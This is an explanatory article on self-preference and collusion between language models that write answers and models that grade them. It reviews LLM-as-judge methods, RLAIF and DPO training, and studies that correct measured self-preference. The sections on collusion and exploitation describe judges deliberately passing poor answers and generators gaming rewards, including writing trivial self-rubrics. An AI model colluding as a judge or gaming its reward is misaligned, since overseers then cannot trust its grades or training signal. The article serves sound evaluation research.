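# Self-preference and collusion between generator and evaluator models

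## How language models came to grade language models

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to grade its own output higher than other output of equal quality. Researchers have measured it since 2023, when developers began using strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, instead of people, to grade chatbots' answers. A related concern is collusion, in which the model that writes an answer and the model that grades it settle on a grade the answer has not earned. Public benchmarks use model-assigned grades to rank models, and developers also use these grades in training, so grading errors can shape the next model's behavior.

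The generator is the model that writes an answer. The evaluator, or judge, is the model that scores the answer, compares it with another, or accepts or rejects it. One model can do both jobs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 write summaries of news articles, grade summaries, and guess which ones they had written, changing only the instructions between tasks. The "self" in "self-preference" means that the same underlying model is both generator and evaluator. It doesn't imply that the model has a sense of self, and a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

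### Three grading formats

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two models answer a question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, then explain with three examples how this affects daily life. GPT-4, as judge, picks the model that covers interest rates, inflation and employment over the one that repeats itself about the money supply.

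A judge model's verdict on a pair of answers can depend on their order. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in under 24%. The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair twice, once in each order.

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, for instance by giving a news summary a mark from one to five. With many models to rank, this requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs. However, separate scores can miss small differences between two answers, and the scale may shift when someone replaces the judge.

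A rubric breaks the grade into items that the judge ticks one at a time. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, prints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Among its items, the answer must name exactly five artifacts, each must come from a different culture and period, and the language should stimulate curiosity. The grade is then a weighted sum, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes as

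$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $c_k$ one item of the rubric, $s$ the judge's score on that item and $w_k$ the item's weight. Suppose the two factual items above weigh 3 each and the item on language weighs 1. Five well-chosen artifacts in dull prose would then earn 6 points out of 7.

All three formats work with or without a correct solution for the judge to consult, but having one can make the judge much more accurate. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers to ten maths questions, presenting the answers in two orders for each question. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3. GPT-4 misjudged the answers to one elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. A judge without a solution to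 consult is called a reference-free judge, and it is the only kind available for essays, advice and most conversation.

### From grades to training

Until 2022, the standard way to make a chatbot helpful and harmless was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, typically tens of thousands. Developers trained a second model, called the preference model or reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. They then adjusted the chatbot to write answers that this model scored highly.

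In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of the human work with a model's judgement. They began with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, asked it to criticise and rewrite its replies according to written principles, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. That model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave a feedback model both answers and one of sixteen principles, drawn at random, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They combined 182,831 of these machine comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a preference model on both sets. The preference model's score served as the reward in the last stage of training.

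The judge in this procedure was closely related to the generator but not identical to it. It was usually a pretrained model from the same in-house series, but when the researchers wanted step-by-step reasoning, they used the helpful model from the start of the process. In comparison tests, crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues called the final stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which has since become a default method.

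Language models came to grade other language models largely because they are cheaper than human graders. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by a strong model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise, but not a bias that the judge repeats on every pair.

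A judge's verdict on two answers yields a preference pair: a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while holding the model near a frozen copy of its starting state. For a single pair the quantity to minimise is

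$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log G(a)-\log G(b)]\bigr), \qquad G(y)=\frac{p_{\text{now}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

Here $a$ is the chosen answer and $b$ is the rejected one. $G$ is the probability of an answer to the question under the model in training, $p_{\text{now}}$, divided by its probability under the frozen copy, $p_{\text{start}}$, so it measures how much that probability has changed since training began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as $G$ for the chosen answer rises relative to $G$ for the rejected one. In practice, this can happen even when both answers become less probable, if the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

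The formula has no term for whether the chosen answer is better, so it treats the judge's label as correct. It also gives more weight to pairs that the model in training currently ranks opposite to the label. If the judge has picked the worse answer and the model has come to favour the better one, the update is larger than usual.

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for human preferences, but Lambert reports that most of the popular DPO datasets now use preferences from a strong model. Judges such as GPT-4 tend to prefer text like their own, so the "chosen" responses in these datasets are slightly more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style. Training an unrelated model on this data can shift it toward the judge's preferences.

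Reinforcement learning can also use the judge's score directly. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the update makes the better-scored answers more probable. *Autorubric* (2026) gives a small example. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model, was trained on a set of 402 prompts, with a fifth held back for validation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked its answers against an average of about seven rubric items per prompt. Fifty training steps cost about 12 dollars in judge fees. The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. To test whether the gain depended on that judge, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini grade new answers from the model before and after training. The result also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive, because the test used different answers as well as a different judge.

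Some developers now train a model on its own grades, and others let a pool of models take turns as author and judge.

### The first report of a bias

The use of models as judges spread after Zheng and colleagues compared model verdicts with human ones. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and maths, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

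The same work gave the bias its first common name, "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. Zheng and colleagues compared six models' win rates under human and model judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited and the differences were small, the researchers concluded that they could not tell whether the bias existed. A controlled test was difficult because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

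That was a reasonable verdict on 2023 data, and newer models show the same pattern. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, compared the average scores that judges gave to answers from three models and found that the judges tended to score their own answers higher. Average scores still can't establish bias, though, since a model may score its own answers higher because they are better.

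### The same model on both sides

In 2023, language models used as judges mostly graded other models' answers on benchmarks. Their judgments are now used at several stages of a model's life cycle, and at some of these stages a model grades its own output.

Ranking models is the oldest use of language-model judges. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark with GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge, and found that this judge ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did and Claude models lower. Adding Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the effect. Many evaluations have no second judge from another developer. In health care, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies used GPT-family judges, and 27 of those used no other family.

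Judges' ratings also determine what a model learns from. The Kimi team describes training its open model, Kimi K2, on simulated tool-use sessions that a judge rated well against a rubric. For tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a research report, Kimi K2 grades its own outputs to produce the reward.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also expanded its models' role in grading their own output over two generations. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used DeepSeek-V3's own judgements, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions, after the model had matched the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of judging ability. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional separate reward model. The network in training grades its own attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its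 writing and judging together. DeepSeek argues that this makes grading more robust, because the grader can use the model's full reasoning ability, and that the method needs few human labels. The argument about robustness holds for errors that the model can catch by reasoning longer, but not for errors that it treats as true. *AudioRSI* (2026) applies a similar design to models that reason about sound, using a copy of the generator's weights as the critic, but it also keeps a reward for the correct final answer.

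More recently, language models have also begun to grade long reports written by AI agents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents, points out that most evidence on judges concerns preferences between short texts. For an integrity check, the judge must instead read a long report, search a large file system and decide whether particular statements have support. No one had tested whether such verdicts change when the judge's developer also built some of the agents, so the researchers graded a sample again with a second judge.

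### Three things called collusion

A poor answer can get a high grade in at least three ways. The word "collusion" covers all of them, but each requires different evidence.

Two models that learned from the same data have the same gaps, so the judge overlooks the generator's mistakes without anyone intending it. The health-care review argues that a GPT judge will give high marks to clinical text containing errors that GPT models systematically miss, because neither the generator nor the judge recognises them as errors. To test for this, researchers use an answer key to count the wrong answers a judge accepts, then compare the rate for related models with the rate for unrelated models of similar skill. A judge that is only lax will accept wrong answers from both groups at about the same rate.

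Exploitation arises in training, when the generator changes in whatever way raises its score, including ways that have little to do with quality. In an early instance, Bai and colleagues trained a chatbot with Constitutional AI for too long, and it began to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. The danger grows when the generator also influences the standard. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes a rubric, answers the question, and earns part of its reward for meeting its own rubric. The paper warns that the model could write a few trivial items and meet them all, so the method also checks the answer against an outside rubric. Detecting exploitation requires tracking both the judge's score and an independent measure of quality over a training run, to see whether the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving.

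In ordinary speech, collusion means deliberate leniency. The judge sees that an answer is poor and passes it anyway, because of who wrote it or what the grade will bring about. High marks for a model's own work are weak evidence of this, since a model can favour its own text without recognising it. An experiment has to keep the text fixed and vary what the judge knows about the author or the consequences of the grade. If the marks change, the judge is responding to something other than the text, but that could be a crude association with a name. The evidence for intent is stronger if the judge can point out the flaw when nothing depends on the grade, but passes the same answer when something does.

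## Separating self-preference from better answers

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and this is hardest to rule out for the strongest models. They write the best answers on most tasks, so biased and unbiased judges would both give them a high win rate. Researchers therefore need to estimate the win rate a model's answers deserve before they can test whether the model gives itself a higher one.

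### Questions with an answer key

The most direct solution is to ask questions whose answers a program can check. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and short programming tasks with test cases (MBPP+). The judges were eleven open models: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, four Llama 3 models from Meta and two Gemma 2 models from Google.

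Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a Llama with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and a rough measure of its size) to GPT-4o. The judge was not told which model had written each answer. It saw every pair in both orders, and if it picked a different answer each time, the result counted as a tie.

With an answer key, the researchers could set aside the pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Harmful self-preference occurs when the judge's own answer is wrong, the opponent's is right, and the judge picks its own anyway. Against one opponent, its rate is

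$$\frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one}}{\text{pairs where the judge's answer is wrong and the opponent's is right}}$$

and a judge's overall rate is the plain average over the seven opponents.

Most of the self-preference was justified. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on general knowledge and 0.90 on code. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the judges on maths, preferred its own answer in 55% of maths comparisons. When it picked its own answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was the right one 97% of the time.

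But on the questions they got wrong, the stronger models tended to do worse as judges. Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 86% on maths and 73% on general knowledge, compared with 33% and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B. The trend was weaker on code, where Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 3B both had a rate of 44%.

The 86% is an average that gives every opponent equal weight, regardless of how many problems each comparison covered. The rate was 100% against the five weaker opponents, but probably on only a handful of problems each, because a strong model seldom fails a problem that a weak one solves. Against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, it was 53% and 50%.

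The judges in the main experiments gave their verdicts immediately, but Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested whether reasoning first helps. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step, its harmful rate fell from 71% to 56% on maths and from 50% to 30% on code. The rates were 35% and 5% for a model with the same backbone that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. That model also wrote its own answers and so made different mistakes, which means longer reasoning may not explain the whole difference. On general knowledge, the rate was almost the same with long reasoning as with short (56% against 57%), possibly because further reasoning can't supply a fact the judge lacks.

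### Other models as the reference

For open-ended tasks without an answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as its reference, called the gold judgment. A model's bias score is the win rate it gives itself minus the win rate the gold judges give it, so a positive score means that the model rates its own answers more favorably than the gold judges do.

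The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. On 500 open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so if anything it underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that Llama gave it on the same pairs would have suggested self-preference.

The method depends on the quality of the gold judges. In a check on 100 pairs, human annotators and the gold judges gave the stronger of two Llama models similar win rates, 63% and 66%. But they agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs, compared with about 54% expected by chance at those win rates. The gold verdicts are informative, but they contain enough error that a bias score of two or three points is weak evidence about any one model.

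The subtraction also removes any preference that the gold judges share with the tested model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual translation benchmark, has a similar limit. Its three judges come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the analysis compares each judge's score for an answer with the average of the other two. If all three favor phrasing typical of language models, comparing their scores will not reveal that preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce shared preferences by choosing gold judges from outside the tested model series, although Gemini and the tested Gemma models both come from Google.

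A related design uses no gold judge and instead compares how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For every answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. The answer's quality cancels out because both ranks are for the same text. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

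Part of that gap comes from the outside judges' own self-preference. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, the other seven answers move down by a seventh of a place on average. If all eight judges favoured themselves equally, each would be raising its own answer by about 1.07 places, and the other judges' self-preference would account for the rest of the gap.

Scores need one more correction than ranks, because some judges are stricter than others. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientists' real requests, uses a double difference:

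$$\bigl(\text{judge's score for itself}-\text{judge's score for the others}\bigr)-\bigl(\text{peers' score for it}-\text{peers' score for the others}\bigr)$$

Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and other models' answers 5 on average, while its peers give the judge's answers 7 and the other models' answers 6. The gap is 3 points in the judge's scores and 1 point in its peers' scores, so the excess is 2 points. Strictness lowers both scores from the same judge equally, and real quality widens both gaps, so neither affects the excess.

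These designs can't distinguish a model's bias toward its own answers from its preference for certain qualities in any answer. A model trained to value thoroughness will write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly, whoever wrote them. In *K-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. The researchers could not tell whether Sol had recognised a related model's answers or disagreed with the other judges about quality, and they called Luna's combined rank the least trustworthy number in the benchmark.

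### How wrong verdicts add up to a bias

The two 2025 studies seem to disagree about model size. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models had higher harmful rates, while Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased. When paired with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 had a bias score of 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion. A formula in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how both findings can be true.

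Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, here the share of comparisons in which its own answer really is the better one. Let $h$ be how often it prefers its own answer when that answer is worse, and $l$ how often it prefers its own answer when that answer is better. As judge, the model awards itself a share $a\,l+(1-a)\,h$ of the wins, when it has earned a share $a$. The bias is the difference:

$$\text{bias}=a\,l+(1-a)\,h-a=(1-a)\,h-a\,(1-l)$$

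The first term on the right is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly picks the other answer. If the accuracy is 0.6, the judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons and worse in 40. If the judge prefers its own answer with probability 0.40 when that answer is worse and 0.85 when it is better, it wrongly picks its own answer 16 times and the other answer 9 times. The bias is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07, so the judge reports 67 wins for its own answers instead of the correct 60. Gold-judgment scoring estimates the same quantity, with the gold judges' win rate in place of $a$.

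A judge that picks at random is not biased for or against its own answers, but the formula can make it look biased. Both preferences are 0.5, so the formula reduces to $0.5-a$. The judge appears to overrate itself by 40 percentage points if its own answers are better only 10% of the time, and to underrate itself by the same amount if they are better 90% of the time.

The smallest Qwen's score of 41.7 looks much like this. Roytburg and colleagues tested the same pairing and found that the model preferred its own worse answers 49.8% of the time, close to chance. At the other extreme, a model whose answers are better in 95% of comparisons could pick its own answer in 80% of the other 5% and gain only 4 undeserved wins in 100, so its harmful rate would be high but its overall bias small.

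### Swapping in another model's mistake

An imperfect judge sometimes picks a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, so the harmful rate would be above zero even without self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong is especially likely to misjudge answers to it. To measure how much of the harmful rate comes from poor judging, Roytburg and colleagues devised a control they call the evaluator quality baseline.

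One test uses questions on which the judge and another model both gave worse answers than a reference model. The judge compares each of the two worse answers with the reference answer. If it chooses the other model's answer as often as its own, authorship made no difference. Any self-preference should appear as a positive difference when the rate at which it chooses other models' worse answers is subtracted from the rate at which it chooses its own.

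On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34% of the time, an excess of 20 points. (The first figure is lower than the 86% above, possibly because the researchers averaged the probabilities behind the verdicts and combined the opponents differently.)

The researchers applied the control to 16 judges and nine datasets, mostly by repeating earlier experiments, including those of both Chen teams and of Panickssery and colleagues. The AlpacaEval results show how much the correction can change the measured self-preference. In these comparisons, Qwen2.5 models of increasing size judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B.

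| Judge | Preference for its own worse answers | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The uncorrected rate falls as the models grow, while the excess rises from about zero to almost 12 points. (Over all its opponents, the 7B model's excess is 4.9 points.) The small models judge badly in general. The larger ones judge better, but a larger share of their mistakes favours their own answers. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so the same three models that Chen, Wang and colleagues used as gold judges decided which answers were worse. Some of a large judge's "mistakes" may therefore be cases where it was right and the gold judges were wrong.

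The paper's best-known number, 89.6%, is easy to misread because it appears with different meanings. According to the abstract, 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the bias survives. The conclusion reports nearly the opposite, with only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeding the control over 37,448 comparisons. A summary for lay readers describes 89.6% as the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference.

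The version in the conclusion fits the detailed results. The control removes about 99% of the measured preference on MATH500, 89% on code, 83% on translation, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on a test of truthfulness. So 89.6% is best read as the share of total apparent self-preference, not of cases, that the judges also show toward other models' worse answers.

The 51% figure is presumably the share of examples that belong to a significant result for some judge on some dataset, since a single example can't be statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, 16 of the 33 results on the three benchmarks with answer keys remain significant. Some of these are tiny, such as an excess of one percentage point for Llama 3.1 8B on code. About half of the results can therefore remain significant even though most of the measured preference disappears.

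Despite the 89.6% figure, earlier researchers had measured real errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted how often judges preferred their own wrong answers, and those verdicts were wrong whatever caused them. The control changes the explanation for most of them from favouritism to poor judging. On questions that a judge had failed, its uncertainty about its own answer also correlated closely (0.85) with its uncertainty about another model's, which again points to poor judging.

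The control also weakens the case for reasoning as a remedy. When judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the excess for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU fell from 10.3 points to −4.8, but the excess for Qwen2.5 14B on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning can reduce a judge's harmful rate by making it more accurate, without reliably removing its bias toward its own answers.

### Is another model's wrong answer a fair match?

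The control subtracts some errors that still matter. If the judge and another model both wrongly believe option C is correct, the judge will favour C whichever of them wrote the answer, and the control will count none of this as self-preference. This is right for isolating the effect of authorship, but a shared false belief can also lead a generator and an evaluator to agree on an undeserved grade, so a small excess does not rule out that kind of collusion. Anyone who ranks models with such a judge still gets all of its wrong verdicts, including those the control subtracts.

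The control excludes questions that only the judge got wrong, because no other model's wrong answer can replace the judge's. Self-preference might be strongest for these unusual errors, and the control could not detect it.

A judge might also favour a substitute answer because it came from the same developer, which would raise the baseline and hide some self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by excluding substitutes from the judge's model family, and the results barely changed.

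The match can also be unfair in the other direction, because some wrong answers are easier to reject than others. A strong model's failed proof may contain one subtle error, while a weak model's may make no sense from the first line. A judge that accepts the first and rejects the second could be responding only to how easy the error is to spot. The excess would then overstate the judge's self-preference.

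Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter ways of choosing substitutes. One kept only those that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and the other kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over the three benchmarks with answer keys, the excess for Qwen2.5 32B was 11.6 points with all substitutes, 11.8 with those that gave the same wrong answer, and 3.9 with the two closest models, where the standard error was just as large. For Qwen2.5 72B the three figures were 12.8, 7.9 and 7.9. The researchers consider these results consistent with their main findings. The excess stays positive for both models, but its size depends heavily on which models serve as substitutes, and for the 32B model it is indistinguishable from zero when only the two closest models are used.

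The summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had tested show how poorly matched substitutes could make a judge look biased against itself. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 preferred its own worse summaries 47% of the time and the substitutes' worse summaries 70% of the time, an excess of −23 points. The substitutes were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released after GPT-4. If these newer models wrote better summaries, a judge that ignored authorship would also have chosen those summaries more often.

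Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, addressed the same difficulty with a different measure. They used tasks in which a program can check each requirement, such as an instruction to write without commas or a test that a piece of code must pass. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes failures by models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

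On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge this accurate will catch nearly all of a small model's broken programs, which makes the ratio's denominator tiny, while its own rare failures are probably harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues tested whether subtler errors could explain the bias, it shrank in some cases but did not disappear. That makes a real self-preference more likely, but the ratio of 20 is not a reliable measure of its strength.

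### Taking the writing away

Even a well-matched substitute differs from the judge's own answer in style. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to remove this difference by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style. The bias score of one Llama 3.1 8B model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, so style seems to account for part of the bias. The rest could come from the content of the answers, or from traces of the original wording that survived the rewrite.

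*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) goes further by removing the models' own prose from what is judged. Models selected sets of constraints for a story from a shared pool, and ten models judged the selections. The choices still differed enough between models to reveal which model made them. When the judges did not know whose selection they were grading, self-preference disappeared. After the researchers corrected for selection quality and judge strictness, a small bias against the judges' own selections remained.

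These two results suggest that much of the self-preference found in blind tests depends on how an answer is written. The evidence is indirect, because picking constraints for a story is very different from answering a doctor's question, and a model's preferences among selections may be weaker.

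## The size and direction of the bias across models and tasks

Some judges are harder on their own answers than on other models'. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, most of them from 2025. Seventeen had a statistically significant bias, eight in favour of their own answers and nine in favour of other models'.

### Choosing between equally good answers

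The test needs pairs of equally good answers, which Yang and colleagues found without human labels. All 20 models answered the same 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, for about 78 dollars in total. Yang and colleagues used the average of their marks as the measure of an answer's quality, and counted two answers as equal if they were no more than 0.25 points apart. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.25 points) and Kimi K2 Thinking (9.375) both advised cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

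Each model then compared its own answer with its equals from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted only firm choices, in which the judge picked the same answer both times. The bias score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{equal pairs in which the judge firmly picks its own answer}}{\text{all equal pairs that include its own answer}}-\text{baseline}$$

For the baseline, the judge compares equally good answers by two other models, one of which is chosen in advance as the target. The baseline is how often the judge firmly picks the target's answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. Its baseline was 43.4%, so its score is 0.307.

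| Judge | Firmly picks its own answer | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | 0.124 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | 0.100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | 0.090 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | 0.024 |
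| Kimi Linear 48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −0.043 |
| Kimi-Dev 72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −0.117 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

(The table leaves out seven models that failed a basic test of judging ability.)

Subtracting Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for judges that waver or favour a position, but not for general preferences for a style, which they say it also cancels. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs in which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes. A judge that likes bullet points and writes them would still pick its own answers more often than the baseline.

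The measure of quality is also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between answers counted as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, a fair result given that the researchers chose difficult cases.

Random marking errors would only add noise to the scores, but a preference shared by GPT-5 and Gemini would shift them. If both overrate Claude's answers, the answers they rate equal to Claude's are actually better, and Claude will appear to underrate its own answers more than it does. The cut-off for treating answers as equal matters less. When it was varied from 0 to 0.75 points, LongCat's score stayed between 0.27 and 0.34 and Claude's between −0.20 and −0.23.

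### Better judges are not fairer

To test basic judging ability, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs of answers in which one was at least 2.5 points better. Seven of the 20 models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, were close to chance, which is surprising for strong reasoning models. The prompt told judges to reply with only a single letter, so the format may have caused the failures.

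The 13 models that passed got 81% to 87% of this test correct, but their bias scores ranged from −0.229 to 0.307. The quality of a model's own answers did not predict its bias either. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the same number of parameters, but only V3.2 clearly favoured itself.

Yang and colleagues call capable judges with a score above 0.08 "Machiavellian". The experiment offers no evidence of the strategy that this name suggests. The judges saw unlabelled answers and had nothing to gain from their verdicts.

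The researchers also tried to reduce the bias with a prompt that asks which answer is better on each of the five qualities before asking for an overall choice. Across four models that favoured themselves, the average bias fell by 31.5%. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, which implies that the other three improved by only about 10% to 20% on average. The prompt still let the judge output only its final letter, so the results don't show whether it made the five comparisons. The researchers did not test the prompt on models that are biased against their own answers.

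Their results by type of task are less dependable. For story and text writing, they report a score of 0.86 for Qwen3 235B Thinking in one place and 0.336 in another.

### Using human marks to measure quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured quality with people instead of models. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators marked each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source, and the nine models marked the same answers. A regression then splits each model's mark into parts:

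$$\text{mark}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,\text{own}+\lambda_j\,\text{family}+\eta_d+\epsilon$$

$S$ is the average human mark, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely judge $j$ follows it. The constant $\alpha$ is common to all marks, $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, $\eta_d$ adjusts for the quality being marked and $\epsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it and 0 otherwise. Self-preference is $\gamma_j$, the extra marks a judge gives its own answer when people rate it no higher than another. With $\beta_j=0.8$, $\gamma_j=0.25$ and the other terms at zero, an answer that people mark at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge, or 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

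GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers.

Errors in the human marks could produce part of this pattern. All three annotators gave the same mark 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.28 where 1 is perfect. Noisy human marks make $\beta_j$ too small, so the regression accounts for only part of the quality of good answers. If a judge writes good answers, some of the unaccounted quality is included in $\gamma_j$ and looks like bias. Strong models would then seem to favour their own answers, and weak models to disfavour theirs. GPT-3.5, one of the weaker models, does not fit this explanation.

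Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in this study, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself in the test by Yang and colleagues. The studies used different model versions, grading formats and measures of quality, any of which could explain the different results.

### Rubrics reduce the bias but don't remove it

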